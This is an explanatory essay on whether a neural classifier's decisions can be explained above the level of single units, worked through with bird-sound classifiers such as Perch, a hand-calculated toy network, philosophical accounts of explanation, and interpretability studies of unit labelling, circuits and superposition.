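# Can a neural classifier's decision be explained above the level of its units?

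## What happens inside a network when it labels a call a falcon?

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories, such as photographs by animal or sound recordings by bird. It takes in a recording as a long list of numbers, multiplies and adds these in many successive stages, and outputs one number per category. People choose the layout of the calculation, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers the program multiplies by, using many labelled examples.

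Anyone with a copy of a classifier can print out every number that leads to a given label, which nobody can do for a birdwatcher. But a birdwatcher who identifies a call as a falcon's can usually give a reason, perhaps that the call was harsh, fast and level in pitch, and the printout contains no such reason. Interpretability research tries to explain what trained networks compute, and much of it looks for a level of description between individual numbers and the final label. Researchers disagree about whether such a level exists.

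Bird-sound classifiers make a convenient case because they are small by the standards of current AI and birders already have many words for what they hear. The best known is probably Merlin Sound ID, part of a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026) put its coverage at 2,066 species in January 2026, and The Spokesman-Review's *App-driven birding attracts flocks of enthusiasts to Colombia* put it at roughly 2,300 by May. Ecologists who leave recorders in forests for months tend to use BirdNET, which Cornell develops with Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany. BirdNET's *Models* lists 6,522 classes for version 2.4, from June 2023. BirdNET (2025) released a preview of version 3.0 with a warning that the model would still change. The preview has since grown to 11,560 species, according to *BirdNET v3.0 Models (GPU-native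 full + regional catalog)*.

Google DeepMind's Perch is the easiest of these systems to follow from end to end because *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of nearly every stage. Of Perch's 14,795 classes, 14,597 are species (frogs, insects and mammals as well as birds) and the rest are general sounds. Perch is also still current, since *MetaPerch* (Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer, 2026) treats it as the state of the art and uses it as the starting point for a new model.

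### From sound to picture

A microphone turns sound into a string of readings. Perch processes five seconds of sound at a time, at 32,000 readings a second, so a clip of our falcon arrives as 160,000 numbers. Little about the bird is visible in these numbers, so Perch converts them into a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, pitch rises from bottom to top, and brightness shows loudness. To make it, Perch cuts the clip into overlapping slices of 20 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures how much energy each slice has in 128 bands of pitch between 60 hertz and 16 kilohertz. The result is a grid of 500 by 128, or 64,000 values.

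An experienced reader can learn a lot about a sound from such a picture. A whistle on one note appears as a horizontal line, a rapid series of notes as a row of closely spaced strokes, and a harsh sound as a smear across many frequency bands. According to All About Birds, automatic recognition took off when researchers began treating sounds as images and using software that already recognised photographs.

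The picture is also biased towards human hearing, because Perch spaces its pitch bands on the mel scale, which follows the way people judge distances between notes. The review *Computational bioacoustics with deep learning* (Stowell, 2022) lists this among several standard choices that bias classifiers towards what people can easily perceive, at the risk of losing details that matter to the animals. This bias slightly helps anyone trying to describe a network's workings in a birder's words, though it only concerns the network's input.

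### Units, weights and layers

The basic part of the network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a single number. A large input raises the result if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The unit usually also adds a constant, called the bias, and then performs one more step, which Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks* describes as passing the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, extra stages would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

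A unit's activation is the number it passes on for a given input. Activations differ from clip to clip, unlike weights, which stay fixed after training.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one before it. In networks for pictures, most layers are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer receives only a small patch of the grid, such as three values by three, and copies of the unit with the same nine weights cover the other patches. A stroke in the spectrogram therefore produces much the same activation whether it falls early or late in the clip. This design also has far fewer weights to set than one in which every unit has its own connection to every value. At least 83 of the articles in Stowell's survey used convolutional networks.

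Perch's convolutional part has 12 million parameters (weights and biases). Over successive layers, the 500-by-128 grid shrinks to 5 by 3, while the number of activations at each position grows to 1,536. The program then averages the activations over the 15 positions, which reduces the falcon call to a list of 1,536 numbers. Averaging discards position, so anything about timing or pitch that matters to the label has to show in which of those numbers are large.

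The last layer turns the list into scores. Each class has a weight for each of the 1,536 numbers, and its score is the weighted sum. Across all classes, that adds about 22.7 million weights, nearly twice as many as in all the convolutional layers combined. Perch's score for a falcon can therefore be broken down exactly into 1,536 contributions and these can be ranked by size, but Van Merriënboer and colleagues don't attach a meaning to any individual one.

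Scores can be any size, positive or negative, but users want something that looks like a probability. Softmax and the sigmoid function are two common ways to convert them. Perch's training uses softmax, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the shares of all the classes add up to 100%. The BirdNET 3.0 preview uses the sigmoid, which converts each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, so two birds calling at once can both get high values.

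Neither figure is necessarily the probability that the label is right. Wood and Kahl (2024), in *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs*, point out that such scores resemble probabilities but have no unit, and that their relation to accuracy differs between species. A 0.9 for a falcon may be more or less reliable than a 0.9 for a jay.

### Where the weights come from

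Training starts from random weights. The program runs a labelled example through the network and measures how far the output is from the label. It then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. University of Virginia's *Neural Networks* describes the same sequence for networks in general. Perch's designers used 1.54 million recordings and allowed up to 300,000 such steps in a first phase of training and 400,000 in a second.

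Human knowledge of birds enters the process only through the labels. For Merlin, experts draw boxes on spectrograms to mark each sound's time span, pitch range and species, as the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Merlin Sound ID* explains. *Behind the Scenes of Sound ID in Merlin*, by its makers Hoffman and Van Horn, reports that the first version learned from 140 hours of bird sound annotated by experts and 126 hours of background noise. Perch uses coarser labels. Most of its recordings are labeled with a species but not with the times when the bird calls, so some training clips may not contain the bird.

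The label does not describe what the call sounds like in either case. Training rewards the network for giving the right name, regardless of which weights produce it.

In its first training phase, Perch must also identify which of 1.5 million recordings a five-second clip came from, a task that has little to do with species. Chasmai and colleagues suspect that this teaches a network to register things like location indirectly, and they dropped the task from their own model, MetaPerch, to study such influences one at a time. They instead trained MetaPerch to predict the location, the season and the other species in the background, which improved its recognition of birds on most of the test sets in the BirdSet benchmark. They argue that predicting location in particular gives the network an incentive to use ambient sound. Some of the activations behind a "falcon" label may therefore reflect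 surf, traffic or the frogs of a particular valley rather than the falcon itself.

### A falcon by hand

A network small enough to work out on paper can include all of these parts. Suppose it has three inputs, which rate a call from 0 to 1 for how harsh it is, how fast it is, and how much it rises in pitch. It has two hidden units (units between the inputs and the scores), no biases, and two classes, falcon and jay. The weights are invented. The call is rated 0.9 for harsh, 0.8 for fast and 0.2 for rising, which roughly matches the birdwatcher's "harsh, fast and level in pitch".

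| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit h1 | ReLU(1.0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2) | 1.14 |
| Hidden unit h2 | ReLU(0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.2) | 0.42 |
| Falcon score | 2 × 1.14 − 0.42 | 1.86 |
| Jay score | 2 × 0.42 − 1.14 | −0.30 |
| Falcon share (softmax) | 6.42 ÷ (6.42 + 0.74) | about 90% |

The figures 6.42 and 0.74 in the bottom row are *e* raised to 1.86 and −0.30. Separate sigmoids instead of softmax would turn the same scores into 0.87 for the falcon and 0.43 for the jay, which is another reason not to read too much into the 90%.

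ReLU has no effect on this call because both sums are positive. For a smoother call, with harsh 0.2, fast 0.9 and rising 0.1, the sum in h2 would be −0.14, so the unit would output zero.

One step of training can also be worked out on a pocket calculator. Suppose the bird was a falcon. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the share given to the right answer. The error here is 0.11, and it would be zero if the share were 100%. To reduce it, the procedure changes each weight leading into the falcon score by the step size times the missing share, 0.103, times the activation that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the weight from h1 goes from 2 to about 2.012 and the weight from h2 from −1 to about −0.996. The weights into the jay score change by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Even if the hidden units' own weights don't change,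 the falcon's share rises from 89.7% to 89.9%. Perch's weights are the result of several hundred thousand such adjustments, and nobody decided at any point what a given unit should stand for.

The arithmetic in the table is complete. It leaves nothing out and approximates nothing apart from the rounding, and whoever doubts the 90% can redo the sum. A list like this of every calculation that a network performs on one input is a trace. The toy's trace has ten multiplications, a few additions and a softmax. BirdNET 2.4 needs about 826 million operations for one clip, which at fifty to a page would fill more than 16 million pages, but the printout would be just as exact. (Whether such a printout explains anything is a separate matter.)

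It is hard to say in words what h1 and h2 stand for. "Harsh and fast" fits the weights of h1 but doesn't describe every call that activates it strongly. An activation of 1.14 would also result from a call that is as harsh as possible and rather slow (1.0 and 0.28, with no rise), or from one that is only moderately harsh and as fast as possible (0.64 and 1.0). h2 is even harder to describe. An activation of 0.42 can come from a fairly harsh call that is neither fast nor rising, or from a soft, slow one with a rise of 0.42. English has no word for what these calls have in common, and the only accurate description of h2 is its formula.

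### Why the toy flatters the real thing

Even so, the toy is much easier to talk about than Perch. Its inputs already have names, and with so few weights one can skip the hidden units altogether. As long as both of them stay above zero, multiplying out the formulas gives

falcon score − jay score = 1.2 × harsh + 2.7 × fast − 5.4 × rising

and softmax with two classes depends only on this difference. For the call in the table, harshness contributes 1.08, speed contributes 2.16, and the slight rise takes away 1.08. If the rise had been 0.6 instead of 0.2, both scores would have been 0.82 and the network would have split its verdict evenly. So a person can say, truthfully and in English, that the label was "falcon" mainly because the call was fast, and that it would have been a toss-up had the pitch climbed more. That sounds quite like the birdwatcher.

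However, the words in that sentence all came from the inputs, because somebody had to rate the call for harshness before the network processed it. Perch starts from 64,000 values, each giving the energy in one narrow band of pitch during one 20-millisecond slice. None of them is a rating of harshness or speed, and harshness, if the network represents it at all, is a pattern across hundreds of them. The same multiplying-out would at best produce 64,000 coefficients, each for one tiny part of the spectrogram.

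Early classifiers of animal sounds used features that people could name, but the field gave them up for accuracy. Stowell recounts that early work fed simple networks hand-designed measurements, such as the length of a syllable or its peak frequency. Networks that take in the nearly raw spectrogram "dramatically outperformed" them, because reducing a sound to a few measurements discards subtle variation that a network can use. Other older software scanned spectrograms for fixed properties such as duration and frequency range. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Develops an Ear for Birdsong* gives the northern cardinal as a bird for which this works well, since its song is a few long rising notes followed by quick short ones that dip. The software failed on birds with several songs and regional dialects.

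It is unclear what took its place. The same article says that a network picks out millions of properties for itself and that "humans cannot even know what most of them are". It gives no evidence for the "cannot", and a long printout isn't evidence either, because there may well be a pattern that nobody has looked for in the right way.

Perch produces a falcon label through an unbroken chain of calculations that turns 160,000 readings into 64,000 spectrogram values, then 1,536 averages, then one score. These numbers explain the label, but they don't give a reason in the birdwatcher's sense. To give one, someone would need terms for things larger than a single unit and smaller than the whole decision, and would need to show that the network's calculation actually goes through those things. Training does not supply such terms, and none are available yet.

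## What would count as an explanation of one decision?

In *AI3SD Video: Interpreting opacity*, William McNeill (2022), a philosopher at the University of Southampton, finds it puzzling that leading designers of neural networks call their own systems inexplicable or opaque. Designers can inspect everything that goes on inside a network, they usually know all the data it learned from, and they chose its layout and training procedure. McNeill uses this puzzle to work out which explanations are missing.

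As McNeill (2020) points out in *AI3SD Video: Neural Networks and Explanatory Opacity*, the puzzle depends on a view common in neuroscience, that to explain something is to give the mechanism that produces it. Perch's engineers have every connection and every signal, and can run the same moment again, which brain researchers would love to be able to do. On this view, whoever saved the trace of our falcon call has already explained the label. McNeill therefore separates several senses of "explanation". In the "ontic" sense, an explanation is the mechanism itself, whether or not anyone understands it. In the "epistemic" sense, it is something a person can grasp. A trace can therefore be a perfect explanation in the ontic sense without helping anyone understand the decision.

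The sociologist Jenna Burrell lists three causes of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) repeats: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the system. The first two don't apply to McNeill's designers, who know their own system and can read code, which leaves scale and complexity. *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) comes closer to identifying what the designers lack. Beisbart looks for the causes of scientists' complaints about opacity, and one cause he finds is that researchers "currently lack informative higher-level descriptions" of their models.

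### Three levels of description

Many writers take their idea of a "higher level" from David Marr, a vision scientist whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which one can describe anything that processes information. Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that one of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Bird-sound classifier |
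|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the task, and why is it the right one? | Adding up prices, because a bill is the sum of its items | Turning a clip into a species name, because species differ in their calls |
| Algorithmic | What are the steps, and what do they work on? | Adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying | Mostly unknown |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Cogs or a chip | Multiplications and additions on a processor |

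Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply Marr's scheme to neural networks. They say that people know essentially everything, formally, about the implementation level, and they call it a "strange paradox" that this knowledge doesn't add up to an understanding of the whole. One could fairly call multiplying by weights an algorithm, since it gives the same result on any chip, but that doesn't help explain why the label was "falcon". The explanation needs steps larger than a multiplication, whichever level Marr would have assigned the multiplications to.

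A functional description covers what a system or one of its parts does, but not how it is built. "Identifies birds by ear" is a functional description of the whole classifier and belongs to the computational level. "Detects fast repetition" would be a functional description of one part, and a list of such parts in the order they operate would fill the empty cell in the table. A mechanistic description covers which parts produce the result and how they interact to do so. It has to connect the algorithmic level to the implementation, because it must include which units detect the repetition.

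In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2026) describes how biologists make this connection. They divide the behaviour into smaller tasks, divide the organism into physical parts, and then look for the part that performs each task. With a neural network, anyone can list the units, but people lack the list of tasks. They may also be starting from the wrong parts, because studying a single unit in isolation seldom reveals what it contributes. Rabiza adds that explanations of this kind stop at whatever components a field regards as unproblematic. A cardiologist, for example, explains a heartbeat with valves and muscle rather than atoms. Interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on which components their explanations can stop at.

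### Why the trace is not enough

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace the "straightforward explanation" of a network's output. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they assess it against virtues that philosophers look for in explanations, and it does surprisingly well. It describes the network itself and not just its behaviour, it breaks the result down into causes and effects, it is consistent, and a single wrong number would refute it. However, it is "highly complex", and they conclude that it is a valid explanation but not a good one.

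A trace is also unimpressive as an explanation because every network has one for every input. Before any training, with random weights, Perch would give our falcon call a worthless label using exactly the same number of calculations, and the printout would look much the same. So a trace can't show whether a network has learned anything about falcons.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are explainable, and that people who devised special accounts of explanation for them duplicated existing ones. They treat whether a network is interpretable as a separate question. Their disagreement with people who think explanations are missing is partly about which word to use. Someone who counts the trace as a full explanation can still want a different one that a person could follow.

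According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, compression makes an explanation easier to follow. They give the example of an idealised pendulum, whose position one could record thousands of times a second. An equation and the starting conditions reproduce the entire record. In their terms, the pendulum has structure, and random noise has none because no description of it is shorter than the noise itself. They add that shortness alone doesn't produce understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but harder to read.

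Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks must contain such structure because they can generalise, or handle new cases. Falcon calls have regularities, and a network that had only memorised its training recordings would fail on a falcon that wasn't in them. A network that succeeds must have learned some regularity and stored it in its weights. This is a good reason to look for structure, but it doesn't establish that people could understand the structure they found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that as a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and concede that their kind of research is hopeless without it.

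### What "why falcon?" can mean

Someone who asks why the label was "falcon" may want to know why it was falcon and not jay. The choice of rival makes a difference, even in the toy network. Multiplying out the toy's falcon score on its own gives

falcon score = 1.4 × harsh + 1.4 × fast − 2.6 × rising

and for the toy's falcon call, harshness contributes 1.26 and speed 1.12. The falcon score is therefore high mainly because the call was harsh. But in the comparison with the jay, speed counted twice as much as harshness, because harshness also raises the jay's score a little while speed lowers it. So the main reason for a high falcon score is harshness, and the main reason for preferring falcon to jay is speed, on the same call and with the same weights. "Why falcon?" has no single right answer until the person asking says what the alternative was.

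Räz (2024) argues in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that not all explanations involve a contrast, and that those that do can also compare models or training data. For example, one might ask why Perch labels a clip "falcon" when BirdNET does not. The recording is the same, so the answer would have to be some difference between the two networks.

Someone might instead ask which part of the recording mattered. An attribution answers this by dividing the credit for the output among the parts of the input. It might give credit to a run of strokes near the end of the clip and none to a low rumble. It would not show whether the strokes mattered because of their spacing, harshness or pitch.

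How the network got from the sound to the label is a question about the algorithmic level. Two networks could rely on the same half-second of sound but process it differently. One might detect the gaps between notes, while the other might compare the whole half-second with something like a stored template. They would have the same attribution but would probably misclassify different birds.

Finally, the question may be why training produced a network that works this way. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports that the computer scientist Anders Søgaard distinguishes inference-opacity from training-opacity. Inference-opacity is not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opacity is not knowing why its parameters took the values they did, given the training data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly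 distinguishes prediction opacity from learning opacity. It argues that progress on learning opacity would most likely help with prediction opacity too, since the trained network is a direct product of the learning.

That may well be true, but the falcon label does not depend on it. Two networks with identical weights reach the same label by the same route, whatever their training histories. The history is also far longer than the trace. If both phases of Perch's training run to their full length and every step changes every weight, the complete record contains more than 20 trillion adjustments. A single decision is mysterious mainly because of inference-opacity.

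### Who is asking

Zednik, a philosopher, argues that opacity is always relative to a person. He starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, which says a system is opaque to a person who doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the things the person could cite to explain what the system did. They may be weights for one person and objects in the outside world for another, and he regards both kinds of explanation as legitimate.

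His own example is a bank's system for assessing loans, but the scheme also applies to a bird classifier. Suppose a planning office uses one to decide whether a quarry must stop blasting while falcons nest. The volunteer who uploads the recordings mainly needs to know *what* the system does, including which files it accepts and what the output stands for. The planning officer who acts on the output, the quarry's owner who is affected by the decision, and an auditor who checks it later all want to know *why*. The engineers who maintain the classifier need to know *how* it works, because they may have to change it.

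In Zednik's sense of "why", which comes from Marr, answering a why-question means identifying a regularity in the world and showing that the system's behaviour follows it. His example is an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud, so the network sorted the pictures correctly by the weather. A falcon score that depended on the sound of wind against cliffs would be similar. It might do well on most recordings of falcons but would be poor evidence of a falcon at a quarry, which has cliffs whether or not falcons are there.

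Zednik concludes that several of these people can get what they need by "looking out" at the world, without looking inside the system. Zednik is right that they need an explanation in terms of things in the world, since the quarry's owner has no use for a list of weights. But whether the score depends on the bird or the cliff is a fact about the network, and someone has to establish it before anyone can honestly give the owner an answer about birds.

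### One decision or the whole network

Explaining decisions one at a time may be a mistake. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) criticise explainable-AI research for a "divide-and-conquer strategy", in which researchers develop many separate methods, each for a narrow purpose. One method estimates which features of an input counted most towards a decision. Another finds the smallest change to a loan application that would have got it approved. Kästner and Crook agree that such methods are useful, but argue that even many of these answers together don't explain how the system is organised, and that without such an explanation nobody can anticipate what the system will do in unfamiliar conditions.

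The main example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If somebody stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. A method that highlights the important part of a picture would have correctly highlighted the label, but it would not have explained why a written word outweighed a visible apple. Researchers explained the mistake by studying the model's internals, where they found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this, one could predict similar mistakes.

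The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw from it. They want "holistic" explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model, and they admit that this takes much more time and labour than applying single methods. But to explain the apple, the researchers only needed to know what one kind of unit in CLIP does across many pictures. The same should be true of the falcon. The claim that part of Perch detects fast repetition is about thousands of clips, so supporting it requires studying more than one clip, but it doesn't require a complete map of Perch.

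### When a larger description is more than a manner of speaking

If someone says that part of a network "listens for harshness", there should be some way to tell whether they have discovered something about the network or are just using a figure of speech. People often describe machines this way without meaning much by it, as when a driver says a car "doesn't like the cold" without claiming that it has preferences.

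In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is really there in some data if there is a description of the data that is more efficient than listing it piece by piece, whether or not anybody has come up with it. Dennett printed the same black and white stripes several times with different amounts of random noise. When there is little noise, one can describe the picture as stripes and list the few dots that don't fit. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no more efficient than listing every dot, and by Dennett's test the pattern is gone.

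Dennett also used the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square turns off. The rules cover only single squares, none of which move, but one arrangement of five squares, the glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. To follow a glider for 200 steps on a grid of 100 by 100, one can work out 2 million squares or simply predict that it will end up 50 squares further down the diagonal. The prediction can be wrong, because the glider may run into something on the way. Dennett thought the gain in speed was well worth the risk, and that it would be perverse to deny that gliders exist because the rules are only about squares.

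An intermediate vocabulary for Perch would consist of terms that work like "glider". They would refer to things that aren't in the list of calculations, and they would be useful because people could use them to predict the label without doing the calculations.

Dennett allowed that two people might describe the same data differently, one accepting more errors for a simpler description, and that no further fact would settle which of them had found the real pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each network has a single ideal explanation, which they call its ur-explanation, given in terms of the structures the network has learned. Dennett's view seems a safer starting point, since a birdwatcher and an engineer could each have a good account of the falcon label at different levels of detail.

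However, his test does not show how a machine works inside. A short rule that predicted all of Perch's labels would describe a real pattern in its behaviour, even if Perch produced the labels in an entirely different way.

### Four requirements

An explanation of the falcon label should therefore be faithful to the network and much shorter than the trace. It should also be written in terms its audience can use, and let them predict what happens when something changes.

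Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The toy network's short formula for the falcon's lead over the jay skips the hidden units, so it is only behaviourally faithful, and only for some inputs. For the toy's smoother call, the formula gives the falcon a lead of 2.13 and a share of 89%, while the network gives a lead of 1.71 and a share of 85%, because the second hidden unit has dropped to zero and the formula doesn't account for that. An explanation that reproduced every activation would only repeat the trace. A reasonable standard between these two is that each step in the explanation should correspond to something that happens in the network, and researchers have formal tests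 for this.

There is no agreed limit on how long an explanation can be. A birdwatcher's reason fits in one sentence and an engineer might accept twenty pages, but either would be much shorter than a trace. The length has to include the exceptions, as it does with Dennett's stripes, or one could make any explanation short by ignoring the cases it gets wrong. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording doubt that networks allow such a short explanation.

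The requirement about terms rules out the zip file, and it depends on the audience more than the other requirements do. The audience doesn't have to know the terms already. Zednik points out that machine learning often picks up subtle features that people can't easily recognise or label, so some of the right terms may have to be new. People can learn such terms, as beginners at birdwatching learn what "level in pitch" sounds like.

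Prediction is the hardest of the four to fake. If a clip got a high falcon score because the call was fast, slowing the call and changing nothing else should lower the score, and anyone with the network can check this. One can also change the network itself. If a group of units detects fast repetition, switching it off should affect fast calls more than slow ones. Even the trace does badly on prediction, because it covers one clip exactly but one has to run the network again and print a new trace after each change.

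The birdwatcher's description, "harsh, fast and level in pitch", is short enough and uses terms that birders can apply. It is so far only a guess at why Perch gave its label, because it describes the call, and a network could label that call correctly for other reasons.

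## Why can the units not simply be given names?

Perch's falcon score is an exact sum of 1,536 contributions. If each of them came with a name like "harsh" or "fast repetition", the ranked list would already look a lot like the birdwatcher's reason. So the obvious plan is to go through the units, find out what each one responds to, and write it down. Researchers tried this in earnest between about 2017 and 2020, mainly on networks that classify photographs. What they learned probably applies to bird sounds too, since Perch also works on a picture and has the same kind of layers. (A convolutional unit has a copy at every position in the picture, and researchers usually count all the copies as one unit.)

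### Matching units to a list of concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming. They put together Broden, a set of pictures with labels that show where each concept appears, in most cases down to the pixel. Its nearly 1,200 concepts range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, they marked the places in all these pictures where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They scored the match between the marked area and each concept's area by intersection over union, the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one, which is 1 for a perfect match. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

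That cut-off is generous. If a unit marks 100 pixels and the label "dog" covers 100, the two areas need to share only 8 pixels (8 ÷ 192 is about 0.042). But the score also penalizes units that respond to only one part of an object. A unit that marks 100 pixels, all inside a dog that covers 1,000, scores only 0.1.

Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement. In the top convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters agreed with human-written descriptions from an earlier study for 194 of the 256 units. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of those 194, while a second group of raters accepted the human-written one for 91%. In the lowest layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has too few words for simple patterns. The method can only choose from its list, so it labelled a unit "crosswalk" that a person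 had described as responding to horizontal lines. A version for Perch would need recordings with the harsh, fast and rising parts marked. The boxes that Merlin's experts draw would not be enough, since they don't mark harshness or speed.

The best experiment in *Network Dissection* tested whether single units are special at all. It replaced the 256 activations in AlexNet's top convolutional layer with 256 random weighted mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. If the next layer undoes the mixing, the network gives exactly the same answers as before. Yet the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. Single units therefore line up with human concepts more often than arbitrary mixtures do. The follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeats this conclusion. But the two networks behave identically even though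 one has five times as many nameable concepts as the other, so classifying well does not guarantee that a network's units can be named.

### What a longer description buys

A phrase may fit a unit that no single word fits. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used AND, OR and NOT to combine Broden's concepts into descriptions of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network. There were too many possible combinations to try them all, so the search started with the ten single concepts that best fit a unit, extended each by one more concept, kept the ten best results and repeated.

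For example, one unit's best single label was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A three-term formula raised the score to 0.12, and a ten-term formula raised it to 0.17. The ten-term formula includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and excludes football fields and railings. A reader would summarize this as "mostly sports grounds", which is shorter and easier to use, but Broden had no such label.

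Across all the units, the average score was 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. For two areas of 100 pixels each, that is an increase from about 11 shared pixels to about 18. Descriptions up to ten times as long therefore fit 68% better but still left out most of what the units did. An explanation should be short even when its exceptions are counted, and by that standard the better fit does not justify the added length, although some of the misfit may come from noise or from concepts that Broden lacks.

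Mu and Andreas then read the ten-term formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged by eye whether the terms in each formula had a common theme. They found one for 69% of the units. Some themes were obvious from the words, as with "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower". Others were clear only from the pictures, as with "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", where the theme was vertical rails. The remaining 31% of units were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. One of them had the three-term description "operating room OR castle OR bathroom".

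Even when a description fits a unit well, the unit may be a poor basis for a decision. The scene network was more accurate on pictures that activated its well-described units (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas also examined a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, and there the correlation was −0.60. One of its easily described units was active when the second sentence contained words like "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping". These words often appear in contradictions in the training data, so the unit is a crude shortcut, which is why it is easy to describe. A unit in Perch that deserved the name "wind on cliffs" would be similar. Finding it would be very useful to the quarry's owner, but it would not be a reason to trust the falcon label more.

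### Cars, cats and a unit for both

Names alone would not show how the units work together. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also tried to read the weights between named units. They spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1, a photograph classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They called a group of features and the weights that connect them a circuit.

Their car detector shows what an intermediate vocabulary could look like. It is a unit in one of the later layers that draws on earlier units for windows and wheels. The weights from the window units are strongly positive towards the top of the patch that the car unit covers, and those from the wheel units are strongly positive towards the bottom. One can therefore say that the unit detects cars by detecting windows above wheels, and point to the weights that make this true. This description is both functional and mechanistic,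 and it is much shorter than a trace.

Olah and colleagues had unusually good evidence for some of these claims. They showed curve-detecting units artificial curves at many angles, and they rotated photographs to check that one unit's activation faded as its neighbour's rose. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. They found unexpected units too, which respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, and probably help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had to coin a name for these, "high-low frequency detector", but the idea takes only a sentence to explain. The right terms for Perch may also be unfamiliar but easy to learn.

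However, the same network contains a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used synthetic pictures designed to activate the unit, which showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. They therefore ruled out that the unit was responding to something subtle that cats and cars share.

Units with several meanings make circuits hard to interpret. A weight from a car unit to a wheel unit can be interpreted, but if two units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and its value can't be right for all of them. Explaining a falcon score would run into the same problem. If a unit in Perch responded to both a falcon's chatter and a squeaking gate, the trace could correctly show a large contribution from that unit and still leave open whether there was a bird in the clip.

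One layer of the network has a unit that detects cars well, but the next layer has no unit just for cars. The car feature is instead spread over a number of units that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves units for other uses.

### Three features in two units

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out when this happens by studying networks small enough to analyse completely.

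Take a layer with two units and three features to store: chatter, hoot and croak. With one unit per feature, one of them has to be left out. Instead, each feature can have its own direction, which is a pair of numbers that it adds to the two activations in proportion to its strength. Let chatter have (1, 0), hoot (−0.5, 0.87) and croak (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn on paper, these are three arrows of equal length pointing to the corners of a triangle. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's own pair of numbers and adds the results. It then cuts negative totals to zero, as ReLU does. (The two units themselves have no ReLU in this model, so their activations can be negative.)

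| Present in the clip | Activations of the two units | Read-outs for chatter, hoot, croak | After cutting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatter | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Hoot | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Chatter and hoot | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the later layer recovers it exactly. The other two features produce false read-outs of −0.5, which the cut removes. When two features are present, the later layer recovers each at half strength, because their directions partly cancel. When all three are present, they cancel completely, and the layer looks the same as when no feature is present.

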